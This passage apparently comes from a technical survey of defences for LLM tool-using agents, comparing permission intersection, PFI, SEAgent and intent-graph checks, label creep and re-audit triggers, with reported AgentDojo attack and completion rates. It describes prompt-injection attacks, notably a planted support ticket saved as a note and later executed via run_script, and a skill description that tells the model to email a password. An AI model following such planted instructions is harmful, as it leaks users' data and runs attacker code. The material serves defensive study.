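C is the secrecy level of the chain, taken from its most secret tool or from the input data (C₀). φ is 1 if any tool's data must not leave the company. Z is the set of network zones in which all the tools may run. Adding a tool can tighten these limits but never relax them. Checking tools in pairs is not enough. If three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, each pair shares a zone but no zone is common to all three, so the system rejects the chain.

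By default, every tool also needs clearance for the chain's highest secrecy level. A looser mode drops this requirement but still keeps secret data away from outbound tools. During the session, the system raises the secrecy level whenever the agent opens something more secret, and ends the session before a call that would send protected data out.

With 32 tools under 16 policies, the default mode blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples, while the looser mode blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. Schneider and colleagues measured neither attack success nor task completion, so these figures show only how strict the rules are, not how well they protect an agent or how much work it can still do. Their email policy was incompatible with every other policy in both modes, so the support agent could not read a ticket and answer it. Yet the rules would allow read_ticket, write_note and run_script together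 if all three handled confidential data inside the company, because the rules track how secret the data is, not whether a stranger wrote it.

Delayed attacks can get past PFI and SEAgent too. Suppose the agent saves a planted ticket as note 17 on Monday, and on Thursday an employee asks it to run note 17. The employee typed the number, so PFI finds no placeholder in the call. PFI could have raised an alert on Monday only if the company had classed write_note as privileged. SEAgent clears its graph and the agent's context after each request, so it would connect the note to the ticket only if its memory component retrieved the ticket. A reviewed script store stops this attack regardless of what the agent remembers.

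### Checking single calls against the request

Shavit's own system, published in November 2026, checks tool calls against the user's request instead of following data between tools. Before the agent reads any tool output, a language model turns the request into an intent graph, which lists the task's steps, the tools each step may use, limits on their arguments and any required order. Ordinary code then compares each call with the graph. Text planted in tool output can't add a step, because the graph already exists when the agent reads that text.

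Shavit replayed logged AgentDojo runs of a GPT-4o model from May 2024 and checked which calls the system would have stopped. On 76 tasks held back for testing, the full version reduced attack success from 45.7% to 3.3% but flagged 40.4% of harmless tasks. A lighter version dropped the rules about order and let the agent freely read the user's own data. It blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks and flagged others for review, and harmful actions succeeded in 4.3% of attacked runs.

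If the employee asks the support agent to summarise the ticket queue, run_script is not in the intent graph, and the system blocks it without any information about the notes database. If the employee asks the agent to find and run a fix for the slow website, run_script belongs in the graph. The employee hasn't named a note, so the graph probably doesn't restrict the note number, and a call that runs the planted note would pass. In Shavit's tests, 61.2% of the steps left the arguments unrestricted.

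| System | Test | Attack success without and with it | Task completion without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | AgentDojo | 81.4%, 0% | 81.4%, 61.9% |
| PFI | AgentBench OS | 100%, 0% | 89.5%, 68.4% |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | 39.1%, 0% | Not reported |
| Permission intersection | Catalogue of 32 tools | Not measured | Not measured |
| Intent graph, full version | AgentDojo, replayed | 45.7%, 3.3% | 67.1%, estimated 41.7% to 49.1% |

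The rows do not give a fair ranking. The undefended agents on AgentDojo differed widely, partly because the researchers used different models and Kim and colleagues added attacks of their own. In the replays, Shavit also assumes that a blocked agent gives up, but a real agent might find another way to finish the user's task or the attacker's.

### When labels spread too far

Systems that track sensitive data can become too strict as a session goes on, because they treat more and more of what the agent writes as private. This is called label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a better arrangement of agents and tools can reduce it.

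They simulated the spread of labels without running a language model. In most experiments, each task had 20 tool calls divided among at least five agents, and some calls introduced sensitive data. The researchers measured lost usefulness as

L = sensitive tool calls / all tool calls

where a call counts as sensitive if it introduces sensitive data or if the agent making it has already received some.

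Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the loss of usefulness. Connecting agents directly also reduced it, because a go-between that relays sensitive data becomes sensitive itself. With four sensitive calls, a network that sent everything through a central agent lost about five percentage points more than the best arrangement. But linking every pair directly takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20, and somebody has to monitor them all. Even the best arrangement lost some usefulness, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent label creep. They argue that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to lower a label.

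The result depends on strict assumptions. Data is either sensitive or not, an agent that receives any sensitive data stays sensitive, agents remember everything, and nothing can lower a label. These assumptions make some loss almost inevitable.

A defender of run-time enforcement can reply that working systems relax these assumptions. PFI labels separate pieces of data, so the trusted agent's context stays free of untrusted data, and a user can approve stored text as trusted. SEAgent clears the context after each request. The measure of loss is also pessimistic because it counts every sensitive call, including the many that would be allowed, such as saving a private record in a private store. Kim and colleagues report completion rates, which are more direct evidence of the loss, and expect these rates to improve if models are trained to use placeholders.

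These replies have weaknesses. Users can tire of approval requests and approve them without checking, and clearing the context can hide a delayed attack. They also don't help the Microsoft proposal, in which a session's secrecy level can only rise. Schneider and colleagues suggest dividing long workflows into shorter chains and checking each separately. The support company could similarly start a new session for each ticket, so that one customer's records don't restrict the reply to the next customer.

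### When to audit again

Adding a tool requires a new audit, even if the tool looks harmless, because it can connect two existing tools. For example, a tool that copied notes into the reviewed script store would reopen the path to run_script. Adding a seventh tool to the support agent raises the number of ordered pairs from 30 to 42, so the auditor has to check the 12 new pairs and repeat the path search. Under their permission rules, Schneider and colleagues argue, a reviewer can consider only the new tool because adding it never relaxes the chain's combined permissions, but this doesn't hold for a tool graph.

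A changed description can matter as much as changed code. *PACE* illustrates this with a skill whose code always sends an email with whatever text the model supplies. One version of its instructions tells the model to use a fixed template, and another tells it to copy a password from the context. A reviewer who read only the code would approve both, because it is identical. The company can save a fingerprint of each server's version, tool list and descriptions, and audit again when any of them changes. Schneider and colleagues write that developers have an incentive to write permissive policies for their own tools, so a separate security team should set the minimum requirements.

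Widening a credential's access changes what a path can do, even though every edge stays the same. If the support account gained access to payment details, the existing paths from query_customers to send_email could leak those too. The auditor should revise the power and secrecy labels and rank the paths again.

A new store, particularly a memory that the agent keeps between sessions, can connect tools that had no edge between them. A new way to write to an existing store, such as an online form for customer records, can turn a trusted tool into an entry point.

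Changing the model does not change the graph, but it makes the old test results unreliable. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, Shavit found that the undefended agent followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs, far below the older model's rate. But in Li and colleagues' tests of PACE, the most effective group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded every time against an undefended agent using the newer gpt-5.6-luna. The company should therefore repeat the tests with several kinds of attack, including on the paths the auditor marked "not reproduced in 20 runs".
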